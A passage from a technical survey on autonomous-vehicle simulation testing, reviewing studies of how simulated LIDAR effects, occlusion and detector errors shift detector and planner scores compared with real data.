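### Adding real detector errors

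A few researchers have begun to give benchmark planners imperfect object lists. Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, fed real camera detections to two nuPlan planners at 1,440 moments from 60 scenarios. They ran the same detector on low- and high-resolution images and scored the planner's decision in each case. They made similar comparisons on other datasets, with braking controllers and other planners.

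When higher-resolution images changed the score, they made the decision worse in 34 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and planner. In one nuScenes scene, the detector found a bus only in the high-resolution image but placed it in the car's path when it was actually off to the side. The braking controller then braked hard unnecessarily. Most differences between the two lists had no effect, and the braking score changed in only 273 of 3,376 nuScenes frames.

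Both lists were imperfect, so comparing them doesn't measure the bias of a perfect list. The positions in these detections also came from a single camera image, which makes distance hard to judge. A LIDAR would probably have misplaced fewer objects. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that a planner's score rises steadily with the quality of its list.

### Hiding road users from benchmark planners

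*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a complete object list. It adds pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles to Waymo recordings, each emerging from behind an obstruction and coming into conflict with the test vehicle. It runs each closed-loop test twice, once with hidden road users removed from the planner's list and once with the obstructions made transparent.

A road user counts as visible if at least one of five rays from a sensor 2.3 metres above the ground reaches its centre or a corner within 80 metres. Areas away from roads, crossings and recorded paths also block the view, except where the recording car had a clear line of sight to a road user. These areas stand in for the missing buildings, but they may also include open lawns that wouldn't block the view in reality.

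Three of the five planners use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that sets a car's speed from the distance and speed of whatever is ahead. One is the basic version, one drives more slowly, and one assumes there may be road users in hidden areas and slows down for them. PDM-Closed, also rule-based, simulates several candidate paths and picks the best. LatentDriver learned to drive from data.

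The table gives collision rates in two groups of tests. In the 61 pedestrian tests, the team's search found a safe manoeuvre only if the pedestrian had been visible earlier. In the 140 cyclist tests, a safe manoeuvre was still available after the cyclist appeared. The complete-list figures for cyclists are calculated from the published differences.

| Planner | Pedestrians: hidden ones removed | Pedestrians: complete list | Cyclists: hidden ones removed | Cyclists: complete list |
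|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic IDM | 100% | 7.2% | 29.3% | 18.6% |
| Slower IDM | 11.6% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Occlusion-aware IDM | 23.7% | 7.2% | 7.1% | 18.5% |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8% | 53.5% | 32.9% | 25.0% |
| LatentDriver | 73.9% | 73.9% | 68.6% | 68.6% |

The pedestrian figures show how much a complete object list can matter in the worst cases, not in ordinary driving. Ma and colleagues chose these tests because earlier visibility decided the outcome. They chose them using a reference vehicle that drives much like the basic IDM planner, which largely explains that planner's collision rate of 100 per cent.

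The cyclist tests are a fairer comparison because the cyclist followed the same timetable whatever the planner did. In some of the pedestrian tests, the pedestrian waited until the test vehicle came close, so a planner that slowed down early could change when the pedestrian stepped out. In the cyclist tests, the complete list still reduced collisions for basic IDM and PDM-Closed, by 10.7 and 7.9 percentage points.

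LatentDriver did not perform better with the complete list. Ma and colleagues think this is because the model considers only road users within an area of 80 by 20 metres, which can exclude someone approaching from the side.

The complete list helped the occlusion-aware planner in the pedestrian tests, where seeing the pedestrians earlier was decisive. In the cyclist tests, however, this planner collided more often with the complete list, so a score obtained with perfect information is not always an upper bound. When the obstructions are transparent, the planner no longer adds hypothetical road users behind them, so it no longer slows down as a precaution and collides about as often as basic IDM. A benchmark that gave both planners the complete list would have shown almost no difference between them, although the occlusion-aware planner had only a quarter as many collisions as basic IDM when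 the cyclists were hidden.

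## Ray casting in game engines: the gap measured with object detectors

A planner test that uses an object list, perfect or not, leaves out the detector. Including the detector requires simulated raw sensor data, which many testers produce with a game engine, the software that draws a video game's world and computes its physics. Game engines have a fast ray-casting function, and their cars and people usually have more detailed shapes than GPUDrive's boxes. Researchers can run the same detector on real point clouds and on ones simulated by ray casting, then compare the scores.

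### The shape on screen and the shape the rays hit

A game engine usually stores two shapes for each object. The render mesh is the detailed surface of small triangles drawn on screen. The collision mesh is a simpler shape that the engine uses to detect when objects touch. Ray casting is normally part of the physics system, because games use it for tasks such as checking whether a shot hits someone. Its rays therefore stop at the collision mesh, so a simulated LIDAR may measure a few flat panels where the screen shows a curved car.

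If the collision mesh is larger than the drawn object, the object hides too much of what is behind it. If an object has no collision mesh, rays pass straight through it and the sensor detects things the object should hide. RoboticsLabURJC, a robotics group at a Spanish university, found that CARLA's LIDAR did not detect grass because the grass had been left without a collision mesh so that cars could drive over it.

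Some simulators use the drawn surface instead. According to Unity's *What is a LiDAR?*, the Unity engine's ray-traced LIDAR tests its rays against the objects' actual geometry, which requires a graphics card that supports ray tracing.

### People as cylinders in GTA V

Researchers made several early LIDAR datasets by modifying Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V), a commercial video game with a large and realistic city, and calling its built-in ray-casting function. SqueezeSeg, one of these projects, left pedestrians out of its data because the game's physics often reduced people to cylinders.

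*Precise Synthetic Image and LiDAR (PreSIL) Dataset for Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hurl, Czarnecki and Waslander, 2019) describes a second fault. Beyond about 30 metres, the rays passed through some vehicles and hit whatever was behind them. These vehicles were visible in the camera image but absent from the point cloud. The cylinders, in contrast, probably blocked too many rays, because they filled the gaps between a person's arms and legs.

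Hurl and colleagues replaced ray casting with the depth buffer, in which the graphics card stores the distance to the nearest drawn surface for each pixel. Their program works out the direction of each laser, finds where that direction falls in the camera image and reads the depth of the four surrounding pixels. If the largest depth is less than 1.08 times the smallest, the program interpolates between the four. Otherwise it takes the nearest pixel, because blending the depths of a pedestrian at 20 metres and a wall at 30 would put a point in the air between them. At 20 metres the program still blends across gaps of up to 1.6 metres, so a pedestrian standing just in front of a wall may have a fringe of false points.

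The method also requires the camera and the LIDAR to be in the same place, and the resulting point clouds cover only the 90 degrees ahead. The PreSIL dataset contains more than 50,000 frames. Detectors trained first on it and then on KITTI, a public set of recordings from German roads, gained up to 5 per cent in AP on KITTI. That figure measures the benefit of extra training data, not how much harm the cylinders had done.

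### What CARLA's rays hit

In 2019, Hurl and colleagues wrote that CARLA's LIDAR also cast its rays at basic collision meshes. CARLA's *release 0.9.10* (2020) introduced new collision shapes, which gave the LIDAR a more detailed picture of the scene. CARLA's tutorial *Generate detailed colliders* explains how to give a vehicle a second, more accurate collision shape for the LIDAR alone.

Several years later, Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025) found in *Synth It Like KITTI* that moving vehicles in CARLA 0.9.15 still had low-resolution collision meshes, each made of a single material. Even a coarse mesh can include a bonnet lower than the roof, so CARLA should avoid much of the excess occlusion in the earlier example of the waiting car. But because the mesh has only one material, rays stop at the windows just as they do at the doors, and everything behind the glass is hidden. A real LIDAR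 can usually measure through glass to some degree.

CARLA's *RayCastSemanticLidar.cpp* retrieves only one hit per ray, so it produces no multi-echo returns. It also spaces the lasers evenly, the error that Degenstein and colleagues corrected by hand. According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, all points from one simulation step show the same "static picture" of the scene. If the simulator takes ten steps per second and the LIDAR turns ten times per second, traffic stands still for the whole sweep. Shorter steps would divide the sweep into slices and reduce this error.

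### Random drop-off and intensity without materials

By default, CARLA discards 45 per cent of its rays at random before casting them, which also saves computing time. It can then discard further points according to their intensity, the strength of the returning light. The formula in CARLA's *RayCastLidar.cpp* is

I = exp(−a·d)

where d is the distance and a is a constant for the atmosphere, 0.004 per metre by default. The formula has no term for the material or the angle of the surface, so a black tyre and a reflective number plate at the same distance have the same intensity.

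In its second step, CARLA keeps every remaining point with an intensity above 0.8. Below that, the chance of losing a point rises linearly, reaching 40 per cent at zero intensity. With the default constant, intensity doesn't fall to 0.8 until 56 metres, so this step removes no points closer than that. At 100 metres the intensity is 0.67, and the step removes about 6 per cent of the remaining points. The total loss from both steps is therefore 45 per cent near the sensor and 49 per cent at 100 metres.

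Real ray drop is much less even. Guillard, Vemprala and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs* that laser pulses rarely return from glass, while CARLA drops points without regard to material. Random dropping seldom hides an object that many rays hit. If 45 per cent of points are dropped, an object hit by ten rays disappears about once in 3,000 sweeps, and one hit by three rays about once in 11. A dark or shiny surface that returns nothing would be missing from every sweep.

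### The same races, recorded and simulated

Detector scores can show whether such errors matter only if the real and simulated scenes match. In an earlier study, detectors trained on CARLA data scored up to 87 per cent in CARLA and at most 19 per cent on KITTI. The two datasets also contained different roads and cars, so the drop could have come from the sensor model, the scenes or both.

Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, therefore simulated the same scenes they had recorded. Their data came from the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a competition for self-driving race cars, on an oval track in Las Vegas in 2022. Each car drove at up to 70 metres per second and had three LIDARs, which together scanned the full 360 degrees 20 times per second. The team rebuilt the track and cars in a simulator based on Unity and replayed each car's GPS path.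 They kept 6,000 real and 6,000 simulated point clouds, and used two thirds for training, a sixth for validation and a sixth for testing.

They trained two detectors, each on real and on simulated data. PointRCNN works on individual points, and PointPillars groups points into vertical columns. They trained each combination of detector and data type five times, because results vary between runs. The table gives PointRCNN's mean AP for cars within 100 metres, with a required overlap (IoU) of 0.7.

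| Training data | Tested on real data | Tested on simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 51.96% | 62.53% |
| Simulated | 38.23% | 96.82% |

When tested on real data, the detector trained in simulation scored almost 14 percentage points (about a quarter) lower than the one trained on real data. PointPillars showed the same pattern. Since the scenes were the same, most of this loss must come from the sensor model, the 3D models and the labels.

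The gap on real data came from near and distant cars; between 33 and 67 metres, the two training sets gave almost the same result. Distance also had a much larger effect in reality than in the simulator. The score of a detector trained and tested on real data fell from 90 per cent in the nearest third of the range to 16 per cent in the farthest, compared with a fall from 99.9 to only 89.5 per cent for one trained and tested on simulated data.

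### Why noise helped and thinning did not

Huch and colleagues found that real cars had fewer points than simulated ones, an average of 219 compared with 251, and that the real points were more scattered. Some of the missing points were missing from the tyres, which are dark and which many pulses strike at a shallow angle.

The team first added random errors with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres along each simulated ray. PointRCNN trained on this data scored 41.61 per cent on real data, which closed about a quarter of the gap. When they instead removed 20 per cent of the simulated points at random, the score fell very slightly. Removing more points at long range, to match the real distribution, gave almost the same result as random removal.

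Simulated ray drop might still help if it removed the right points. *PCGen* (Li, Ren and Liu, 2022) fitted a ray-drop model to real data and raised the average precision of a detector trained on simulated data from 42.2 to 44.9 per cent. The benefit of noise also depends on the detector. Marcus and colleagues found no benefit from noise, probably because their detector averages the points within small cells.

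### Training in a simulator and testing in one

The 14-point loss matters to developers deciding whether simulated data can replace real training data. Testers usually have a detector already trained on real data and want to know whether they can trust its score in the simulator. The top row of the table shows that such a detector scored 52 per cent on real data and 63 per cent in simulation, so the simulator overstated its performance. Huch and colleagues attribute this to the simulated points being denser and cleaner, especially at long range.

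Part of the difference probably comes from the labels. The simulator has the exact position of each car, but the boxes in the real data came from GPS data that was not synchronised with the LIDAR. In one frame, the box was about 0.8 metres too far back. A perfect detection of a race car 4.88 metres long would have an overlap of only 0.72 with that box, barely enough to count. Label errors therefore lower the detector's scores on real data.

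The experiment also covers only one type of car on an open track, so it provides little evidence about occlusion. The real car's rear wing blocked the LIDAR's view of an area about 10 metres long and 5 metres wide behind it, but the simulated LIDAR could see that area. No car was mostly hidden there, so this difference did not affect the scores.

Marcus and colleagues also tested in both directions, using CARLA as the simulator and KITTI as the real data. They gave the vehicles new collision meshes that kept their materials and let rays continue through glass. In another variant, they copied the two optical centres of KITTI's LIDAR, which measures distant objects more densely than a single evenly spaced sensor. They also computed intensity from the angle and brightness of each surface. The table gives the AP for cars at KITTI's moderate difficulty level.

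| Simulated LIDAR | Trained on CARLA, tested on KITTI | Trained on KITTI, tested on CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Rays stop at glass | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| Rays pass through windows | 62.8% | 68.3% |
| Windows and two optical centres | 64.3% | 76.1% |
| The same, with intensity | 55.5% | 75.4% |

Transparent windows improved results both for detectors trained on real data and for those trained in simulation, which suggests that detectors use the holes in a car's outline to recognise it. Simulated intensity had little effect on a detector trained on real data but lowered the score of one trained in simulation by almost 9 points, so a feature of the sensor model can be adequate for testing but harmful for training.

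The test bias was the opposite of that on the race track. A detector trained on KITTI scored 82.9 per cent on KITTI, higher than with any of the simulated sensors, so testing in CARLA understated its performance. The streets and cars also differed between the two datasets, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the sensor model. But it does show that a detector doesn't always score higher in a simulator with clean, complete points than on real data.

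### Correcting digital twins of two junctions

Two studies from 2026 show how much transfer can improve when researchers correct the simulated objects. Both were entries in the UrbanTwin challenge, in which teams train detectors for roadside LIDARs on simulated data alone. The organisers supply CARLA-based digital twins of two junctions, one in Hannover and one in Los Angeles, and score the detectors on 50 real frames from each.

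Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, began by comparing the simulated objects with real ones.

| Measurement | Digital twin | Real site |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the points on a car, Hannover | 3.4 × 1.4 m | 4.0 × 1.8 m |
| Points on a car, by distance in steps of 10 m | 213, 231, 107, 38 | 406, 456, 213, 70 |
| Median truck, Los Angeles | 5.2 × 2.1 × 2.1 m | 7.8 × 2.8 × 2.6 m |

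Chen and Kuo enlarged the simulated objects to real median sizes and kept more of the points that fell on them. After further training on the corrected frames, three detectors' AP for Hannover cars on real validation frames rose from 0.56–0.57 to 0.62–0.64. AP for bicycles roughly doubled, but only to about 0.08. Because size and density were changed together, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

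The twins also lacked walking pedestrians. Chen and Kuo built some from capsules and ellipsoids, kept only the side facing the sensors and thinned the points to match the number on real people. These figures are hardly more detailed than the cylinders in GTA V, yet detectors trained with them found some real pedestrians. For training detectors, the right size and number of points may matter more than an accurate body shape, although the experiment did not compare the two.

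The training scenes also lacked street clutter. On real validation frames from Los Angeles, two thirds of the confident pedestrian detections were on objects such as bollards, bins and shrubs. The team added eight kinds of clutter to the training scenes as background. For the first Hannover detector trained with clutter, AP for people rose by 0.062 on the validation frames but by only 0.009 on the test frames.

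*Multi-source Collaborative Training and Class-aware Fusion for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR 3D Detection* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the simulated pedestrians in its Los Angeles data were typically 1.84 metres across, compared with 0.74 metres for real ones. Even if perfectly centred, a box of that size could reach an overlap of only about 0.35 with a real pedestrian's box, below the 0.5 the challenge requires. Resizing the simulated pedestrians and thinning their points raised pedestrian AP from zero to 0.142 on 50 test frames. The oversized boxes probably belonged to cyclists, since the challenge counts riders as pedestrians at this site.

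Chen and Kuo placed first for Hannover and fifth for Los Angeles, but their mean AP over all classes was only 0.20 in Hannover and 0.50 in Los Angeles. Although these results concern training, the measurements also suggest how the uncorrected twins would bias a test. Cars with half the usual number of points would be harder to detect than real ones, and a street without bollards or bins would produce too few false alarms.

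### Comparing point clouds without a detector

A tester can look for such errors before training anything. In the density check by Degenstein and colleagues, the similarity score is

DSS = max(0, 1 − (1/N) · Σ |sᵢ − rᵢ| / rᵢ)

where sᵢ and rᵢ are the average numbers of simulated and real points on the object in the i-th one-metre step of distance, and N is the number of steps in which the real sensor recorded any. The score treats errors unevenly. A simulator with half the real number of points at every distance scores 0.5, but one with twice the real number scores 0. By the same formula, Chen and Kuo's uncorrected cars would score about 0.52, although their steps were ten times as wide.

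Besides the even spacing and the true laser angles, Degenstein and colleagues tested a third setting, with 104 evenly spaced lasers in the dense central band of the real sensor and none outside it. It scored 0.656 for the car and 0.558 for the pedestrian. The pedestrian score is practically equal to the 0.559 for the true angles, but it is an average over all distances and does not show that this sensor has almost no coverage close to the vehicle. The lowest laser points only 6.5 degrees below the horizon, so from a roof 1.9 metres high it would pass over a child 1.2 metres tall at any distance under about 6 metres.

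Comparisons of whole point clouds can mislead even more. The UrbanTwin challenge includes a realism score that compares the pooled points of 50 simulated frames with those of 50 real ones. Chen and Kuo divided the space into small cells and matched the real number of points in each. This raised their score for Hannover from 0.589 to 0.947, close to the 0.949 that two sets of real frames score against each other. Only about 29 per cent of the submitted points came from the digital twin, and the team had placed the rest at random within the cells. The frames therefore scored almost as well as real ones, although the cars in them were not realistic.

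Huch and colleagues found a similar problem with the Chamfer distance, which measures how far each point is from its nearest neighbour in the other point cloud. Removing points brought the simulated data closer to the real data by this measure than adding noise did, but adding noise was the change that helped the detectors.

### What a detector score depends on

Detector scores are more useful than these measures because they show whether an error matters to the software, but they also depend on how tightly the labelled boxes fit the cars. Marcus and colleagues trained a detector twice on identical simulated points, first with CARLA's own vehicle dimensions and then with boxes shrunk to resemble KITTI's tighter labels. On real data, AP rose from 37.3 to 62.8 per cent, a far larger change than any they obtained by altering the sensor. When they scored the same detections as rectangles in the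 camera image, the two versions reached 80.8 and 80.7 per cent. Both detectors had found the cars, but the first one's 3D boxes were the wrong size.

Detector scores also depend on which real frames are used. One version of Chen and Kuo's system had an AP of 0.88 for cars on its first validation frames from Hannover and 0.65 on the test frames from the same junction. In validation frames closer in time to the test, 21 per cent of the labelled cars contained no LIDAR points, so no detector could have found them. A low score on those frames is partly due to the labels, whichever simulator supplied the training data. Even a reliable detector score is a poor guide to planning, as the earlier example of the missed pedestrian and the missed van shows.

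Further training on real data can also hide the differences between simulators. Marcus and colleagues trained a detector on each of eight versions of their simulated data, and the detectors scored between 37 and 64 per cent on KITTI. After fine-tuning on about 400 real frames, all eight scored between 80 and 82 per cent. The detector trained on the version with the oversized boxes had been the worst by far before fine-tuning and was second best afterwards.

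## Paired highway scenarios: which missing LIDAR effects change the plan

In 2023, Manivasagam and colleagues at the University of Toronto and Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, tested how errors in simulated LIDAR data affect planning. They ran the same driving software on real and simulated data from the same moments on a highway. They then added the missing sensor effects to the simulation one at a time and measured how much closer the two plans became.

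### Twenty drives and their digital twins

The team needed the laser angles, the firing time of every point and a record of multiple returns. No public dataset they knew of had all three, so they made twenty 20-second recordings on US-101 in California, in light and heavy traffic. The car had a central LIDAR with a range of 200 metres and two shorter-range LIDARs on its sides.

They then built a digital twin of each recording. They merged LIDAR points from several drives along the same road, removed everything that moved and covered the remaining surfaces with small triangles (Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues, 2023, *Supplementary Material for Towards Zero Domain Gap*). They built each vehicle model from the points inside the vehicle's bounding box over about 20 seconds, and mirrored the result to fill in the side that the sensors had missed. The base simulator, which follows the design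 of the earlier LiDARsim, casts rays at the scene and records one point where each ray first hits a surface.

The simulated vehicles therefore have roughly their real shapes, including the gap above a bonnet. The study shows which errors remain when a simulator has fairly good shapes, but it doesn't test box-shaped vehicles.

The driving software was trained on 80 labelled real recordings and on simulated ones, so it may have been less sensitive to the difference between real and simulated data than software trained only on real data.

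The team used three main measures. The first is the absolute difference between the detector's average precision (AP) on real and on simulated data. The second, detection agreement, treats the boxes detected in the real data as correct and calculates the AP of those detected in the simulated data. Two identical sets of boxes score 1, even if both contain the same mistakes. The third, plan discrepancy, compares where the two plans would put the car after five seconds. The study calls this a distance, but its printed formula sums squared distances along the path, so the values are more reliable for comparing simulators than as distances in metres.

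### How much light comes back

Whether a pulse produces a point depends on the power that reaches the receiver. The study gives the LIDAR range equation as

P_r = P_t · D_r² · η_atm · η_sys · σ / (4π · R⁴ · β_t²)

where P_r is the received power, P_t the transmitted power, D_r the diameter of the receiver's opening, R the distance to the target and β_t the width of the beam as an angle. The two η terms are the shares of light that survive losses in the air and in the sensor. The target's cross-section σ depends on its size, its material and the angle at which the pulse strikes it.

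Distance enters as R⁴ because the beam spreads on the way out and the reflected light spreads on the way back. A surface wider than the beam intercepts all the outgoing light, so its σ grows with R². Doubling the distance therefore leaves a quarter of the received power for such a surface, and a sixteenth for a target smaller than the beam. In CARLA's intensity formula, the value falls by only 18 per cent when the distance doubles from 50 to 100 metres.

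The sensor records a return only if the received light stands out against sunlight and other background light. If it doesn't, the return is lost, which is called ray drop. This can happen when the surface is dark, or when the pulse hits shiny car paint at a shallow angle and most of it reflects away from the sensor.

Multi-echo returns can occur because the beam has width, so part of it may hit the edge of a van while the rest continues to the car behind. A beam that spreads by 0.1 degrees is about 17 centimetres across at 100 metres. Leaves and glass have a similar effect because they let some of the light through. These echoes usually come from real surfaces, but light that bounces off metal or water can create "ghost" points in empty space, such as behind a truck.

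Other false points come from exhaust, fog, or light that returns at a different angle than it left. Blooming comes from very bright reflections. A retroreflector such as a number plate can be about a thousand times brighter than an ordinary matt surface (Dudzik, Roschani et al., *Physically-Based Simulation of Automotive LiDAR*, 2025), so even the faint outer part of a beam can trigger a return. The sensor assigns that return to the beam's central direction. This can extend the object's outline by several degrees, and three degrees is about a metre at 20 metres.

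### What moves during a sweep

The sensor's own movement during a sweep distorts the whole scene, an effect called rolling shutter. *LiDAR point clouds correction acquired from a moving car* (2017) gives the example of a car at 50 km/h, which travels 1.38 metres during one sweep. Driving software can correct the distortion because it has a record of the car's movement.

The movement of other road users causes motion blur, which is harder to correct because each one moves differently. Zhang, Khoche and colleagues (2025), in *HiMo*, give the largest possible displacement as

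displacement = v / f

where v is the road user's speed and f is the number of sweeps per second. At 30 metres per second and ten sweeps per second, it is 3 metres. With a single LIDAR, a car's outline is badly distorted only if the car lies where the sweep begins and ends. With several LIDARs that scan the same car at different moments, the combined point cloud can contain two copies of it.

The main error from leaving out motion blur may be in a car's position, which makes the name slightly misleading. The beam of a spinning LIDAR crosses a car in a few thousandths of a second, too briefly to smear it much. But a simulator without motion blur places every vehicle where it will be at the end of the sweep, while a real sensor that measures a car halfway through the sweep records it 1.5 metres further back. For a car 4.5 metres long, that shift reduces the overlap (IoU) between the two boxes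 to 0.5. The study required 0.7, so the boxes would count as a disagreement even though the detector found the car both times.

Because of this geometry, a simulator without motion blur places a car ahead slightly too far away, which gives the planner more room than it would have with real data. In one illustrated scene, the marked distance is 56.79 metres in the real data, 56.82 with simulated motion blur and 57.52 without it.

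### Borrowing the missing effects from real data

The team could simulate rolling shutter and motion blur by giving each ray its own firing time and moving the sensor and traffic to their positions at that time. The behaviour of individual pulses is much harder to simulate, so they took it from the real recordings. They call this an oracle because no simulator could have that information for a new scene.

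They first arranged both point clouds as images, with one row for each laser and one column for each horizontal direction. Points in the same pixel then came from matching pulses. Four operations made the simulated data more like the real data:

- Removing surplus points deletes simulated points where the real pulse did not return.
- Adding echoes copies in the real points that came from multiple returns.
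- Adding missing points copies in real points where the simulator had none.
- Correcting distances moves a simulated point to the distance that the real pulse measured.

The last operation covers several causes, including sensor noise, a simulated vehicle with an inaccurate shape, and a simulated ray that stopped at a window the real pulse went through. Applying all four operations reproduces the real data, so the plan discrepancy is zero by definition.

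| What the team corrected | Difference in AP | Detection agreement | Plan discrepancy at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base simulator) | 0.047 | 0.77 | 3.22 |
| Surplus points removed | 0.035 | 0.75 | 3.30 |
| Echoes added | 0.044 | 0.79 | 2.71 |
| Missing points added | 0.046 | 0.81 | 3.21 |
| Echoes and missing points added | 0.056 | 0.83 | 2.50 |
| Surplus points removed, missing points added | 0.029 | 0.81 | 3.22 |
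| Distances corrected | 0.052 | 0.88 | 1.80 |
| Distances corrected, echoes and missing points added | 0.053 | 0.91 | 1.69 |
| Distances corrected, surplus points removed | 0.009 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Echoes make up about 5 per cent of the points, but adding them cut the plan discrepancy by 16 per cent. In one scene, the detector failed on the simulated data because the echoes were missing, and the planner chose an unsafe path, so the test would have made the software look worse than it was.

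Removing surplus points made the plans slightly worse on its own but much better when combined with corrected distances. The point counts in the supplement suggest why. The base simulator returned a point in about 8 per cent more directions than the real left-hand sensor and 13 per cent more than the right-hand one, but it missed 15 per cent of the directions in which each real sensor recorded a point. Removing the surplus without filling those gaps therefore left both simulated sensors with 15 per cent too few points. This may also help explain why Manivasagam and colleagues found that ray drop needs to be combined with better shapes and materials, and why Huch and colleagues gained nothing by thinning their points at random.

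The last two rows also show how much surplus points matter once the other errors are gone. With distances corrected and all missing returns added, the surplus was the only remaining difference from the real data, and the plan discrepancy was still 1.69. Testing ray drop only on the base simulator would have made it seem unimportant.

### Errors of more than ten metres

The supplement splits the distance corrections by the size of the error. Correcting only errors of up to 2 metres reduced the plan discrepancy from 3.22 to 2.47, which shows that accurate surfaces and realistic noise matter. Correcting only errors of more than 10 metres reduced it to 2.75.

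An error of more than 10 metres usually means that the simulated ray and the real pulse hit different objects. The simulated ray may have stopped at a window or at the edge of an oversized vehicle while the real pulse continued down the road. The second figure is therefore the study's closest measurement of how incorrect occlusion affects a plan. It doesn't isolate excess occlusion, because the simulated ray may instead have passed through a hole in a surface that blocked the real pulse.

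The artist-made vehicle models give a clearer example of excess occlusion. The team bought more than 120 models, about half of them cars, and replaced each reconstructed vehicle with the model of the same class whose bounding box was closest in size. Detection agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.68, and plan discrepancy rose from 3.22 to 3.41. In one scene, the chosen models were larger than the real vehicles and hid a car in the rightmost lane, so the detector missed it. With the original reconstructions, the detector found the car, though not in exactly the right place.

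Here an oversized shape caused a missed detection in a simulator with a realistic sensor layout. The team does not report whether missing the car changed the plan in that scene. A car in another lane may not affect the plan until the planner considers moving into that lane.

Manivasagam and colleagues also tried a mixture of artist-made models and 942 carefully selected reconstructions from other drives. Detection agreement was 0.72, still below the base simulator's, but plan discrepancy fell to 3.06. They suggest that the mixture improved the simulated vehicles directly ahead of and behind the car, which matter most to the planner.

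The simulated background also affected the plan discrepancy. The base simulator had turned measurement noise into solid bumps in the road, and its discrepancy was 3.22. A world with a smooth road had a lower discrepancy, 3.13, even though it had no trees, barriers or anything else beside the road. A smoother reconstruction that kept the roadside lowered the discrepancy to 2.98.

### Moving traffic mattered more than laser angles

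The next table shows what happened when the team removed effects that the base simulator already included.

| Simulated LIDAR | Detection agreement | Plan discrepancy at 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Base simulator | 0.77 | 3.22 |
| Evenly spaced lasers | 0.73 | 3.35 |
| No rolling shutter | 0.77 | 3.15 |
| No motion blur | 0.49 | 4.62 |
| Neither | 0.49 | 4.57 |

Freezing the traffic during each sweep increased the plan discrepancy by about 43 per cent, more than any other simplification in the study. Shorter simulation steps are therefore an easy improvement for CARLA users, since they require no new 3D models or better theory of reflection.

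Rolling shutter had almost no effect. The driving software receives points already corrected for the car's own movement, which removes most of the distortion. Rolling shutter could matter more to software that works on raw points.

Spacing the lasers evenly changed the plans by only 4 per cent. Degenstein and colleagues found that the same simplification badly distorts the number of points on a car, so a large error in the points can lead to a small one in the plan. But the sensors on Waabi's car were different. Each had a field of view of about 40 degrees, and three of them scanned the scene together, which may have made the uneven spacing of lasers in any one sensor matter less.

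### Similar scores, different mistakes

The results also show that a simulator can pass a check of detector scores and still produce different driving. When the team removed surplus points and added missing ones, the difference in AP fell from 0.047 to 0.029, but the plan discrepancy stayed at 3.22. When they corrected the distances instead, the difference in AP rose to 0.052 and the plan discrepancy fell to 1.80. A developer who chose between these two simulators by the difference in AP would choose the one with the larger plan discrepancy.

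Different mistakes can produce the same score, as in the earlier example of the missed pedestrian and the missed van. Detection agreement avoids this problem, but it doesn't reliably predict the plans either. Adding missing points raised agreement more than adding echoes did, but only adding echoes brought the plans closer together.

Distance is part of the explanation. In the base simulator, agreement was 0.95 for vehicles within 40 metres but only 0.35 for those 150 to 200 metres away. Adding missing points raised agreement for the distant vehicles to 0.58 and left it unchanged for the near ones. The average weights all vehicles equally, but the distant ones probably have little influence on the next five seconds of driving.

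The echoes hardly changed agreement at any range, so distance doesn't explain why they helped so much. The improvement may have come from a few scenes in which one detection decided the manoeuvre, but that is hard to tell from only twenty recordings and tables without margins of error. For the same reason, values as close as 3.15 and 3.22 are best treated as equal.

### Other software and other roads

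The team repeated the pulse experiments with two other versions of the driving software. For one version, they retrained the detector with small random errors added to the points. That version's plan discrepancy was 3.07 with the base simulator, 2.47 with echoes, and 0.69 with corrected distances and no surplus points. This pattern was much the same as before.

The other version of the software used only the central LIDAR and predicted which areas would be occupied, without drawing boxes around vehicles. Its plan discrepancy fell from 15.58 to 4.28 when the team corrected the distances and removed surplus points. But adding echoes left it at 15.58, even though the central LIDAR was the one that recorded them. Manivasagam and colleagues describe the two versions' trends as similar, which is true for shapes and distances but not for echoes. The benefit of echoes seems to depend on the software,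 and this version may not have used them.

All the recordings came from one highway in ordinary weather, and the team excluded oncoming traffic. Motion blur would probably matter less in a city. Zhang and colleagues note that most moving objects in the common public datasets travel at less than 40 km/h, which limits the displacement to about 1.1 metres. Hidden pedestrians, though, are a much greater concern on city streets than on a highway, so the study gives little evidence of how occlusion errors affect plans there.

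Because the tests ran in open loop, they can't show whether the effects of a bad plan would have grown or vanished as the car drove on. The measures show that plans differed, but not whether the simulated tests were on average too easy or too hard. The study also reports no collision rates.

### Later attempts to model or measure the gap

Later researchers have modelled some of these effects without taking them from real data. In *Modeling of Motion Distortion Effect of Scanning LiDAR Sensors for Simulation-based Testing*, Haider, Haas and colleagues simulated motion distortion for a LIDAR that steers its beam back and forth with small mirrors, and compared the results frame by frame with drives on a Japanese proving ground. In one simulated frame, a detector found the same object twice, a false alarm that would not appear in a simulator that freezes the traffic and the sensor during each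 scan.

The model by Dudzik and colleagues can separate echoes from surfaces at different distances, but it leaves out pulses that bounce more than once, which cause many ghost points. Simulating these pulses would take considerably more computing, and the team expects them to have little effect in most cases. The Waabi experiments can't show whether that is right, because they added ghost points and echoes from real surfaces together.

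*RealEngine* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller gap for two planners run on real and reconstructed data from the same scenes. With simulated LIDAR and real camera images, the planners' scores differed from those on real data by 0.55 and 0.42 per cent. However, both planners reduce the point cloud to a coarse grid, which hides many errors, and both could also rely on the real images.

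The measure is also biased towards a small gap. Jiang and colleagues compared the plans' scores, not their paths, so two different manoeuvres with equal scores would count as a perfect match. They left out sequences with a score of zero, which a planner can receive for a collision or for leaving the road. Those are the cases where a safety tester would most want to compare real and simulated results.

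The same simulated data can also suit one system better than another. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) tested two camera-based systems on reconstructed scenes. It reports that UniAD's detection performance was practically identical on real and simulated images, while VAD's differed by about 3 points. A realism figure therefore applies to a specific combination of simulator and tested software.

### Waabi's realism score

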